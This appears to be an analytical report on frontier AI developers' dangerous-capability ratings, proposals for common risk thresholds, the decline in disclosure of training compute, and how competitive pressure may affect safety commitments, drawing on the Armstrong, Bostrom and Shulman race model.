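On 1 August, Google DeepMind judged in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had reached an alert threshold, an early warning that it might be approaching the critical capability level. Deep Think outscored the next best Gemini model on every biology and chemistry benchmark shown and often gave more detailed answers to experts' questions, but it offered uplift only in some stages of some scenarios. The company added safeguards and wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

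None of the three companies declared that a model had crossed its threshold. Anterola and colleagues list Anthropic's threshold as "declared crossed", qualified as provisional and precautionary, but even that is stronger than Anthropic's own statement.

Announcements like these are weak evidence about what the models could do. Suppose each of the three developers added safeguards when it judged that the chance its model had crossed the threshold had reached 20%. If the cases were independent, the chance that no model had crossed it would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

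### Similar models or a precedent

Bengio and colleagues describe the extra safeguards of 2025 as a response to test results that left several companies unable to rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On this reading, the models simply reached similar ability at about the same time.

Earlier warnings support this view. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its previous model, it said that its next models might need stronger protection. OpenAI had used the phrase "on the cusp" about deep research, which it released in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. According to Anterola and colleagues, Opus 4 scored about 35% on a SecureBio virology test, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, scored about 41%. Human experts scored about 22%.

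xAI found something similar without making a comparable declaration. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published on 20 August, the company named expert-level biology as its area of highest concern and reported that the model significantly exceeded human experts. But xAI's framework had no level of biological ability for Grok 4 to cross. Its test for release was whether the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

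The companies' doubts were not independent, because the companies relied on some of the same tests. SecureBio assessed ChatGPT agent, supplied tests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind used, and helped xAI build its benchmark. Like METR's outline, these tests are a common source, so a flaw in one could lead several developers to overestimate the danger at once.

Alternatively, Anthropic's announcement may have made OpenAI's easier, and OpenAI's may have done the same for Google DeepMind's. Before May, a developer might have feared that admitting it could not rule out such a danger would alarm its customers or force it to withhold the model. Anthropic had admitted this and still released Opus 4. It also hoped that its report would help others "attempting to implement similar protections". OpenAI and Google DeepMind then both described their own choice as "a precautionary approach", though the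 phrase is common in discussions of risk.

OpenAI's treatment of o3 is the best evidence for this reading. The company released o3 in April without a High rating, yet SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at roughly o3's level on tasks that did not depend on gathering and combining sources. OpenAI may therefore have become more willing to give the rating soon after seeing Anthropic act. But the agent was better than o3 at searching the literature, and OpenAI's argument that small steps add up would eventually have led to a High rating even without Anthropic's example.

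Imitation is less plausible for Google DeepMind's safeguards. Two weeks was enough time to borrow a phrase from OpenAI, but probably not to model the threats, build several layers of protection and have testers attack them. Google DeepMind had also used an alert threshold before, when Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the one for cyberattacks.

Similar ability better explains than imitation why three companies were in doubt within ten weeks. It does not explain why all three announced the doubt and added safeguards, when they could have run more tests or interpreted the results in their own favour. Their existing policies pushed them towards caution, and a rival's example may have pushed them further. NTI's *Risky Business* later recommended OpenAI's classification as a model for other developers, but this shows only that outsiders wanted it copied.

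Internal records could help settle whether OpenAI imitated Anthropic. If OpenAI had planned a High rating before 22 May, Anthropic's announcement cannot have prompted it. Imitation would be much more likely if OpenAI's staff had been arguing for a lower rating until Anthropic acted. Researchers could also run the same tests on the models each company released before and after May 2025. If ratings changed while ability hardly did, that would suggest imitation, or at least a change in how developers decided on ratings. It would also suggest imitation if Anthropic withdrew its safeguards and OpenAI soon did the same without new evidence of its own.

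### The ratings in 2026

Google DeepMind soon withdrew its warning. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November, stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level. The report also concluded that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind had rewritten the threshold between the two findings. The earlier version covered significant help to a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The new version also covered medium-resourced actors but required additional expected harm at a severe scale. The company considered the new version better calibrated to real-world harm.

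Gemini 3 Pro received a lower rating than Deep Think even though it scored significantly higher on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on virology troubleshooting. Google DeepMind relied more on evidence about practical use. Its testers found that the model mostly saved time and seldom gave enough detail to act on. The company also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, which the Frontier Model Forum had coordinated and partly funded. Because the threshold and the evidence changed together, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the lower rating.

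OpenAI and Anthropic kept their cautious ratings, so they were not simply following Google DeepMind. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* treated the next models as High in both biology and computer security. In July, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, Helen King, still said its models had not reached the critical level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

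Anthropic reorganised its thresholds into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers helping stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In April 2026, Anthropic kept its precautionary CB-1 rating for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and judged that neither had crossed CB-2.

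Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic was uneasy with this wording and found it hard to be confident whether a model passed CB-1. The company conceded that CB-2, read literally, would already cover "many models", but it thought this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and it expected to revise the text. Two companies could therefore adopt identical wording and still rate the same model differently, if one applied the words literally and the other applied what it had meant by them.

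The companies also moved in different directions on which weapons to include. Google DeepMind started with biological threats alone, expanded to all four CBRN categories by early 2025, and kept that wider scope. OpenAI started with all four but moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's two thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, but both companies were already concentrating their tests on biology.

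Ratings for computer security differed even more. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. CNA reported on 5 November that OpenAI had since given the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws. GPT-5.6 Cyber had been rated High. Google DeepMind has a single threshold in this area. Its model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), excerpted by ConductAtlas, put that model above the alert threshold but below the critical level. Anthropic's earlier policy had postponed setting a cyber threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category.

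| | Biology, May to August 2025 | Biology, latest 2026 rating described here | Computer security, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could not rule out the lower threshold | Precautionary rating kept for CB-1; CB-2 not crossed (April) | No threshold as of April |
| OpenAI | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Treated as High (August) | Critical for its most capable cyber models (September and November) |
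| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Critical level not reached (July) | Alert threshold reached, critical level not (February) |

The ratings were therefore most alike in August 2025 and diverged afterwards. This is evidence against the companies consistently copying each other's ratings, but it doesn't rule out a brief influence in the summer of 2025. Some of the difference in ratings may also come from differences in the models' biological abilities, which no common test measures.

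There was such a test for computer security. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which the model completed in six of ten attempts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced the required safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no computer-security threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no requirements under it, though Anthropic could still take precautions voluntarily.

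### A proposal for common thresholds

In their July 2026 proposal, Anterola and colleagues argue that companies set thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed one. A developer with a vague or undemanding threshold can claim much the same safety commitments as its rivals while accepting fewer restrictions, which puts pressure on the others to weaken theirs. If they did, it would be an unwelcome form of rivalry-based imitation. The argument is about incentives, and the proposal does not document a case of this happening.

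One proposal is to set a minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving any company free to be stricter. For biology and computer security, it starts from expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks a year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%. Expected harm then rises from $10 million to $20 million a year. If restricting access cuts exposure to a tenth of its level under public access, the increase falls from $10 million to $1 million.

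A biological attack requires success at several stages, so the method multiplies their probabilities. With invented chances of 50% for the informational stage and 10% for each of two practical stages, the overall chance is 0.5%. An AI model that made the informational stage certain would double this to 1%, but could not raise it further without also helping with the practical stages. If an attacker had two independent ways through one of those practical stages, each with a 10% chance, the chance of passing it would be 19% (1 − 0.9²). A calculation that assumes only one route through each stage can therefore understate the risk.

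The proposed biological threshold would apply if, for example, the overall chance of success more than doubled in about one in ten simulated scenarios (the 90th percentile). Most of the help would also have to come at the practical stages, because models already score near the ceiling on informational tests. Unlike "cannot rule out", this threshold would specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it.

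But nobody can apply it yet, because experts have not produced the necessary estimates for each stage and there have been too few sophisticated biological attacks to check such estimates against. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, is widely accepted and still leaves models room to improve, so they present this part as a diagnosis of what is missing. Agreeing on better wording would not solve the problem, since the companies' wording is already fairly similar at the lower level.

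The cyber threshold, by comparison, is ready to use. It would apply to any model that completed the 32-step attack even once within a fixed computing budget, which includes GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The researchers also estimate that public access to such models could add about $68 billion a year in expected harm, far above the $1 billion they use as a reference. That estimate relies heavily on their own assumptions and leaves out the use of AI for defence. They also compare an annual total with a legal figure for damage from a single incident. The test itself does not depend on the estimate.

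For automated AI research, they propose a common threshold of progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. This reconciles OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, because three months at five times the normal rate and a year at double the rate both produce twelve extra months of progress. Using a composite of benchmark scores, they estimate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times its earlier rate. A company could keep up that pace for a year and pass Anthropic's factor of two without reaching the common threshold.

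A common threshold that three companies can all accept will often be weaker than the strictest one already in use. The common biological threshold is also designed for attacks that kill far more than the 50 people in California's cutoff. Anterola and colleagues compare only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Meta, Microsoft and Amazon might object to terms they had no part in setting. No existing body could enforce the common thresholds, and California's fines do not apply to a developer merely for setting a weaker threshold than its rivals.

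## Why reporting of training compute faded

Developers need common measurements to set common thresholds, and training compute once seemed the easiest one to share. Until 2023, developers regularly published it for their largest models. Most of the leading companies have since stopped, so they may have converged on disclosing less.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In the 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI listed the training compute of every model in the series, up to 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) for the largest. Readers could check this figure, because training such a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The largest model had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³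 FLOP.

Google gave even more detail about PaLM, its largest language model of 2022. The PaLM paper reported the total training compute (about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the number of chips, and the share of their theoretical speed that Google achieved. Such figures were useful to researchers studying how a model's performance depends on its training compute.

OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report included charts showing how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but they gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see that the smaller models had used thousands of times less compute than GPT-4, but not how much any of the models had used.

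A compute figure helps rivals separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. Suppose a competitor trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and it does worse than GPT-4. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute, the competitor probably needs more chips, but if GPT-4 took the same amount, the competitor needs better methods. The safety argument for withholding the figure is that it would also help careless developers catch up.

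Competition and safety were both reasons to withhold these details, so OpenAI's decision to withhold them does not show which mattered more. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected this to change. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

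### What other developers published

The table lists what developers published about the training compute of some of their main models, mostly in technical reports and model cards.

| Developer | Model | What it published about training compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (2023) | Nothing in absolute terms |
| Google | PaLM (2022) | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with chips and efficiency |
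| Google | PaLM 2 (2023) | Figures for small experimental models only |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Types of chip, but no total |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 and Claude 3 (2023 and 2024) | No total |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | No total, though the company told an outside academic that it was below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Meta | LLaMA 65B (2023) | About 1.0 million chip-hours |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30.8 million chip-hours |
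| Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (2025) | 7.4 million chip-hours for the two together |
| xAI | Grok-1 (2023) | No total |
| xAI | Grok 3 (2025) | Ten times the compute of earlier leading models, but no total |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million chip-hours |

Google stopped reporting training compute two months after OpenAI did. Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4 and also gave no compute figure, but this was not a change in practice, because it had never published one for a commercial model.

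Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept reporting training compute for the models in the table. Both released these models' weights for anyone to download, so outsiders could already count the parameters, and the companies had less left to keep secret than OpenAI did. But releasing weights does not oblige a developer to report compute, and xAI gave no total for Grok-1 even after releasing the model's weights.

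### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader picture of what companies disclose. A group of academic researchers uses it to score the developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products can run on. Each of its 100 indicators records whether a company adequately discloses one piece of information about the resources that went into a model, the model itself, or how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes all three editions of the index.

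| | October 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Where the information came from | The researchers' search of public sources | Reports from the companies | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | A revised set |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
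| Disclosure of compute | Every company opaque about computational costs | Several companies gave FLOP and hardware for the first time | Training compute among the most opaque topics |

The averages are not directly comparable, because in 2024 companies could put new information in the reports they sent to the researchers. On average they did so for 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. Some of the gain was also easy to make, since several companies earned points just by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data.

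For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added ones on how companies acquire data, what they know about how people use their models, and how they monitor that use. A company could therefore get a different score for disclosing the same information as the year before. The researchers also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Anthropic and Mistral did not send a report this time, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into reporting.

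Even so, scores fell for six companies that took part in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

The compute indicators are easier to compare than the totals because the researchers left them largely unchanged. The nine indicators in 2025 covered hardware, the amount of computation, energy use, environmental effects and how the company divided its compute between uses. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy use, but in 2025 it reported neither. Changes in the scoring cannot explain this withdrawal, although AI21 was not among the companies with the most capable models.

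### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum score alike

Five of the companies in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum. All five finished in the middle group of seven, which averaged 36. The top three companies averaged 78 and the bottom three averaged 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that the Forum's members share an incentive to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

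Companies with similar totals can disclose different things. Two companies that each satisfy 40 of the 100 indicators could have all 40 in common or none. The researchers therefore also compared companies indicator by indicator. In the first edition, they had measured overlap with the simple matching coefficient, the share of indicators on which two companies got the same result.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one company satisfies 40 of 100 indicators and another satisfies 35, with 33 in common. Neither satisfies 58 of the indicators, so they match on 91. If their choices were unrelated and every indicator were equally likely to be satisfied, they would match on about 53. But some information is so sensitive that hardly any company discloses it. If 40 of the indicators were too sensitive for any company to satisfy, unrelated choices on the other 60 would still produce about 72 matches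 across all 100. Companies that keep the same sensitive information private can therefore be expected to match on many indicators.

In the 2025 edition, two pairs of Forum members had strongly correlated practices: Amazon with Google, and Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except information on its AI bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) and on how long it keeps data. Anthropic also disclosed information that OpenAI did not.

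The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, though an agreement within it could explain this. Two companies outside the Forum, DeepSeek and Alibaba, also finished in the middle group, so membership isn't necessary for an average score. The Forum's members are large companies with many of the same rivals, critics and regulators, which could give them similar habits without coordination.

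Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation across the thirteen companies to how much each one values transparency. IBM scored 95 and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Like AI21 and Writer, the other two companies at the top, it sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about a model before buying it. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible, though a company that isn't competing to build the most capable model has less to lose by disclosing.

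### How outsiders estimate compute

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders can try to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public database of such estimates. If outsiders know the parameter and token counts, they can use the same calculation as for GPT-3. Otherwise, they usually multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the developer achieved (utilisation).

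Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2023 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations of the relevant kind a second. The middle of each range gives

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

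The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the arithmetic adds little uncertainty. The estimate is uncertain mainly because OpenAI has not confirmed the report it is based on.

The method can be tested on Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published both the inputs and its own compute figure. Meta reported that training took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, which can each do up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at a utilisation of around 40%. Multiplying these gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% more than Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. Some of the chip-hours may have gone on restarts and other work that did not advance the training. An error of this size matters little when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten.

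For the closed models of 2026, outsiders generally lack reliable values for any of these inputs. Satellite images and power contracts may reveal the size of a data centre, but not how much of it a company used for one model or for how long. Suppose a company has 200,000 H100 chips and trained a model on between half and all of them for 60 to 120 days, at 25% to 40% utilisation. The training compute could then be from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

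Past growth is also an unreliable basis for estimating a new model's training compute. Epoch argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it had focused more on the later stages of training. These stages also make the total harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, or have a model attempt millions of problems and learn from its successes. Two honest companies could count the compute for this work differently, so a single published figure would be less informative than it was for GPT-3.

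### What developers must report, and to whom

Regulators adopted compute thresholds in the same years that companies stopped publishing their training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to CSIS it inspired the thresholds in American state bills. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and the EU can also designate models below it as posing a systemic risk.

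The ten thousand chips in the earlier example needed about twelve days for 10²⁵ operations. They would need 116 days for 10²⁶ and more than three years for 10²⁷.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also record the model's training compute in technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The Commission has to publish a list of the models that pose a systemic risk, but officials must protect trade secrets. A reader of that list may learn that a model is probably above the threshold, but not by how much.

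California uses 10²⁶ FLOP to determine which models its law covers. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a report that includes its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. None of these provisions requires a developer to publish its training compute, and New York's law largely follows California's.

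Confidential filings can help a regulator decide which companies to supervise, but researchers can't use them to compare models, and they give companies no new reason to publish. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index, but Wan and colleagues attribute this mostly to information about how models are distributed and used.

Developers' proposals for new laws leave this arrangement in place. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended that independent evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their own assessments. But it would forbid them to disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and either the cost or the size would be enough for a fair guess at the training compute.

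### Sacks, Anthropic and the 10²⁵ line

In the autumn of 2026, a dispute arose in Washington over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill on AI safety, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, objected that the bill defined frontier models as those above that threshold. In a post of 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he thought that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

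Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports applies only or disproportionately to frontier companies. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) carries his reply at length in Chinese. Sacks put today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold of 10²⁵, which he called an outdated European definition. He also complained that the bill counts compute cumulatively and includes later training, so a start-up that fine-tuned someone else's 10²⁵ FLOP model (trained it a little further for its own purposes) could face audits, embedded evaluators and court-ordered pauses. Small companies, unlike large ones, could not afford these fixed costs.

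He concluded that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", meaning that Anthropic was shaping the rules to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article, quotes this remark with approval but notes that Anthropic has long disputed such accusations, pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it supports.

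Anthropic's June framework contains such an exemption. The framework covers a developer only if its models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt however large its model. If the bill keeps this test, Sacks's start-up example fails, though his objection could still apply to a large company that mainly adapts other developers' models.

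The public statements suggest, but do not confirm, that the bill keeps the test. Anthropic's spokesperson described the bill as aligned with the framework. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, calling the bill a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Cimino responded to what he considered the four main criticisms of the draft, and the compute threshold was not one of them. The "risk thresholds" he defended concern how much harm a model might do.

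Sacks's complaint about cumulative counting applies equally to California's law, which he cited as the more sensible alternative. That law also adds fine-tuning and other later training to the original total, although its threshold is ten times higher. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a narrower rule, under which a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning a 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model with another 10²² FLOP would be far below that.

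The two sides also disagree about what the threshold is for. Sacks wants it to identify the leading companies, which means it should rise as they train larger models. Anthropic wants it to identify potentially dangerous models, and warns in its framework that the compute needed to train one may fall over time. If better algorithms made each operation three times as productive every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. A threshold meant to identify dangerous models might therefore have to fall.

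Some legal scholars would rely less on compute. LawAI, a legal research institute, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on a draft report for California's governor, but recommended combining them with other tools, especially capability tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of individual models. They pointed out that risk also depends on the software around a model and the compute used to run it. Anthropic's test, which combines compute with money, is already a partial step in this direction.

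The argument is harder to resolve without published figures. Sacks's estimate of 10²⁷ is plausible, since Epoch estimated xAI's Grok 4 at around 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, but the leading closed developers have not published totals that would confirm it. Anthropic could publish its own totals, which would show Congress how far its models exceed the proposed threshold.

### Copying or a shared interest in secrecy

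The simplest explanation is that each company benefits from keeping its training compute secret. Businesses seldom tell competitors how they make their products. On this view, the openness before 2023 was the exception, because research labs with little to sell had unusual reasons to share such details. As AI models became valuable products, every developer gained the same motive for secrecy at about the same time.

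Copying could still have affected when companies stopped reporting training compute. Suppose, with invented scores, that a company loses 2 points of advantage over its rivals by publishing the figure. If it stays silent, it loses 3 points from criticism when everyone else publishes, but only 1 when a prominent rival is silent too. Each company then publishes as long as the others do, and stops once a prominent rival stops. If companies had lost only 1 point for silence from the start, each would have stopped whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's example would have made no difference.

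Google's conduct looks most like imitation of OpenAI. It published the training compute for PaLM in April 2022 but withheld it for PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after OpenAI had withheld the figure for GPT-4 and shown that a major developer could do this and still attract customers. That was enough time for Google to copy OpenAI, since removing a number from a report is quick. But Google had also just started competing with ChatGPT, which gave it a commercial reason of its own. Anthropic's conduct looks more like an independent decision, since it first withheld its compute on the day the GPT-4 report came out and cannot have been responding to it.

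Most of the usual signs of copying are missing here. When developers leave out a compute figure, there is no wording to compare. No developer has acknowledged following OpenAI, and only internal discussions could show whether Google's staff cited GPT-4 when they decided what to leave out.

The companies that kept publishing offer better evidence. Meta and DeepSeek disclosed compute for models whose weights they were giving away, and IBM disclosed a great deal while selling to businesses that wanted the information. What each company published matches what it stood to lose fairly well, as would be expected if companies shared an interest in secrecy. AI21 is harder to explain this way, because larger rivals had little to learn from a model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It may have copied the new norm or just put less work into its report.

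A shared interest therefore better explains why the silence has lasted, though OpenAI's example probably made it easier for Google to stop reporting. If a leading closed developer started publishing its training compute again and its rivals followed without any legal duty, that would show that their silence had depended partly on one another. OpenAI has come closest by publishing figures for a different measure, perplexity, and asking others to do the same, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*.

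## What competitive and financial stress does to safety commitments

Developers stopped publishing their training compute as AI models became valuable products, and commercial pressure could also change what they promise about safety. That pressure can be competitive or financial. Competitive stress is the fear of losing position to rivals. Financial stress is a shortage of money or dependence on outsiders for it. A company can have either without the other. Google has ample money but can still fear falling behind, while a start-up with no close competitor can run out of cash.

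### Three predictions that disagree

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid under threat. They take in less information, fewer people control the decisions, and organisations fall back on familiar routines. Amabile and Conti (1999) restate the paper's definition of a threat as an event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests.

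A threatened AI developer might therefore keep its existing safety framework and pay less attention to what rivals have written, in which case developers' frameworks would stop converging. But releasing a new model every few months is also a familiar routine, and threat-rigidity theory does not predict which routine the developer would fall back on. If a handful of executives take over decisions, they may also hear less from their safety staff. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research on threat and rigidity and asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses, and under what conditions.

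The behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963 and Henrich Greve later developed, leads to nearly the opposite prediction. Managers compare their results with a target based on their company's past results or those of similar companies. When results fall short, managers search for new approaches and accept more risk. A developer that planned to triple its revenue but only doubled it might launch a model early or drop a rule that delays launches.

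The same theory predicts that managers become cautious when their company is close to bankruptcy, because they focus on survival instead of the target. Some economic models predict the opposite, because owners with limited liability can lose only what they have left in the company and so may prefer a gamble that could save it.

The third prediction, from rivalry-based imitation, is that developers under competitive stress would follow the leader more closely, whether the leader tightens or loosens its rules. Their frameworks would become more alike, but not necessarily safer.

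### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and the winner takes everything. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

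A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same precautions, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it has also made its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

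*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When µ = 2, the greatest possible difference in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, *s* is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4 and the risk is 60%. A team with four rivals is unlikely to win whatever it does, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

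The paper's formulas also give the risk when teams know more, again with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Information about capability raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting precautions would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts them to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the risk is highest in a close race. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead, the enmity is 1 and the leader sets its precautions at 0.5. The runner-up can overtake by cutting its own to just under 0.2, and would do so because even a small chance of success is worth more to it than losing. The leader can rule this out only by cutting its precautions to 0.3, which raises the risk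 of disaster to 70%, since the runner-up would then have to drop to zero to catch up.

More rivals can make the race safer. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When µ and enmity are both low, the race can also be slightly safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

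These percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts for AI companies. They hold only if there is a single race with a single prize, precautions always slow developers down, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. But AI developers release one system after another and can learn from smaller failures, and several of them sell comparable systems at the same time. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and so is the danger. The model also leaves out money, so it covers only competitive stress.

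In the model, when no team knows anyone's capability, all teams take identical precautions, even though none has seen another's rules. Developers in similar positions could therefore converge on weak safeguards without copying one another, just by responding to the same incentives.

It also suggests a drawback to OpenAI's proposal that developers publish measures of their progress, since rivals could more easily see how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that sharing technology can build trust, and that secrecy can hinder an agreement to slow down together. OpenAI offered its figures as part of such an agreement, so the effect of publishing them on safety may depend on whether rivals accept the rest of it.

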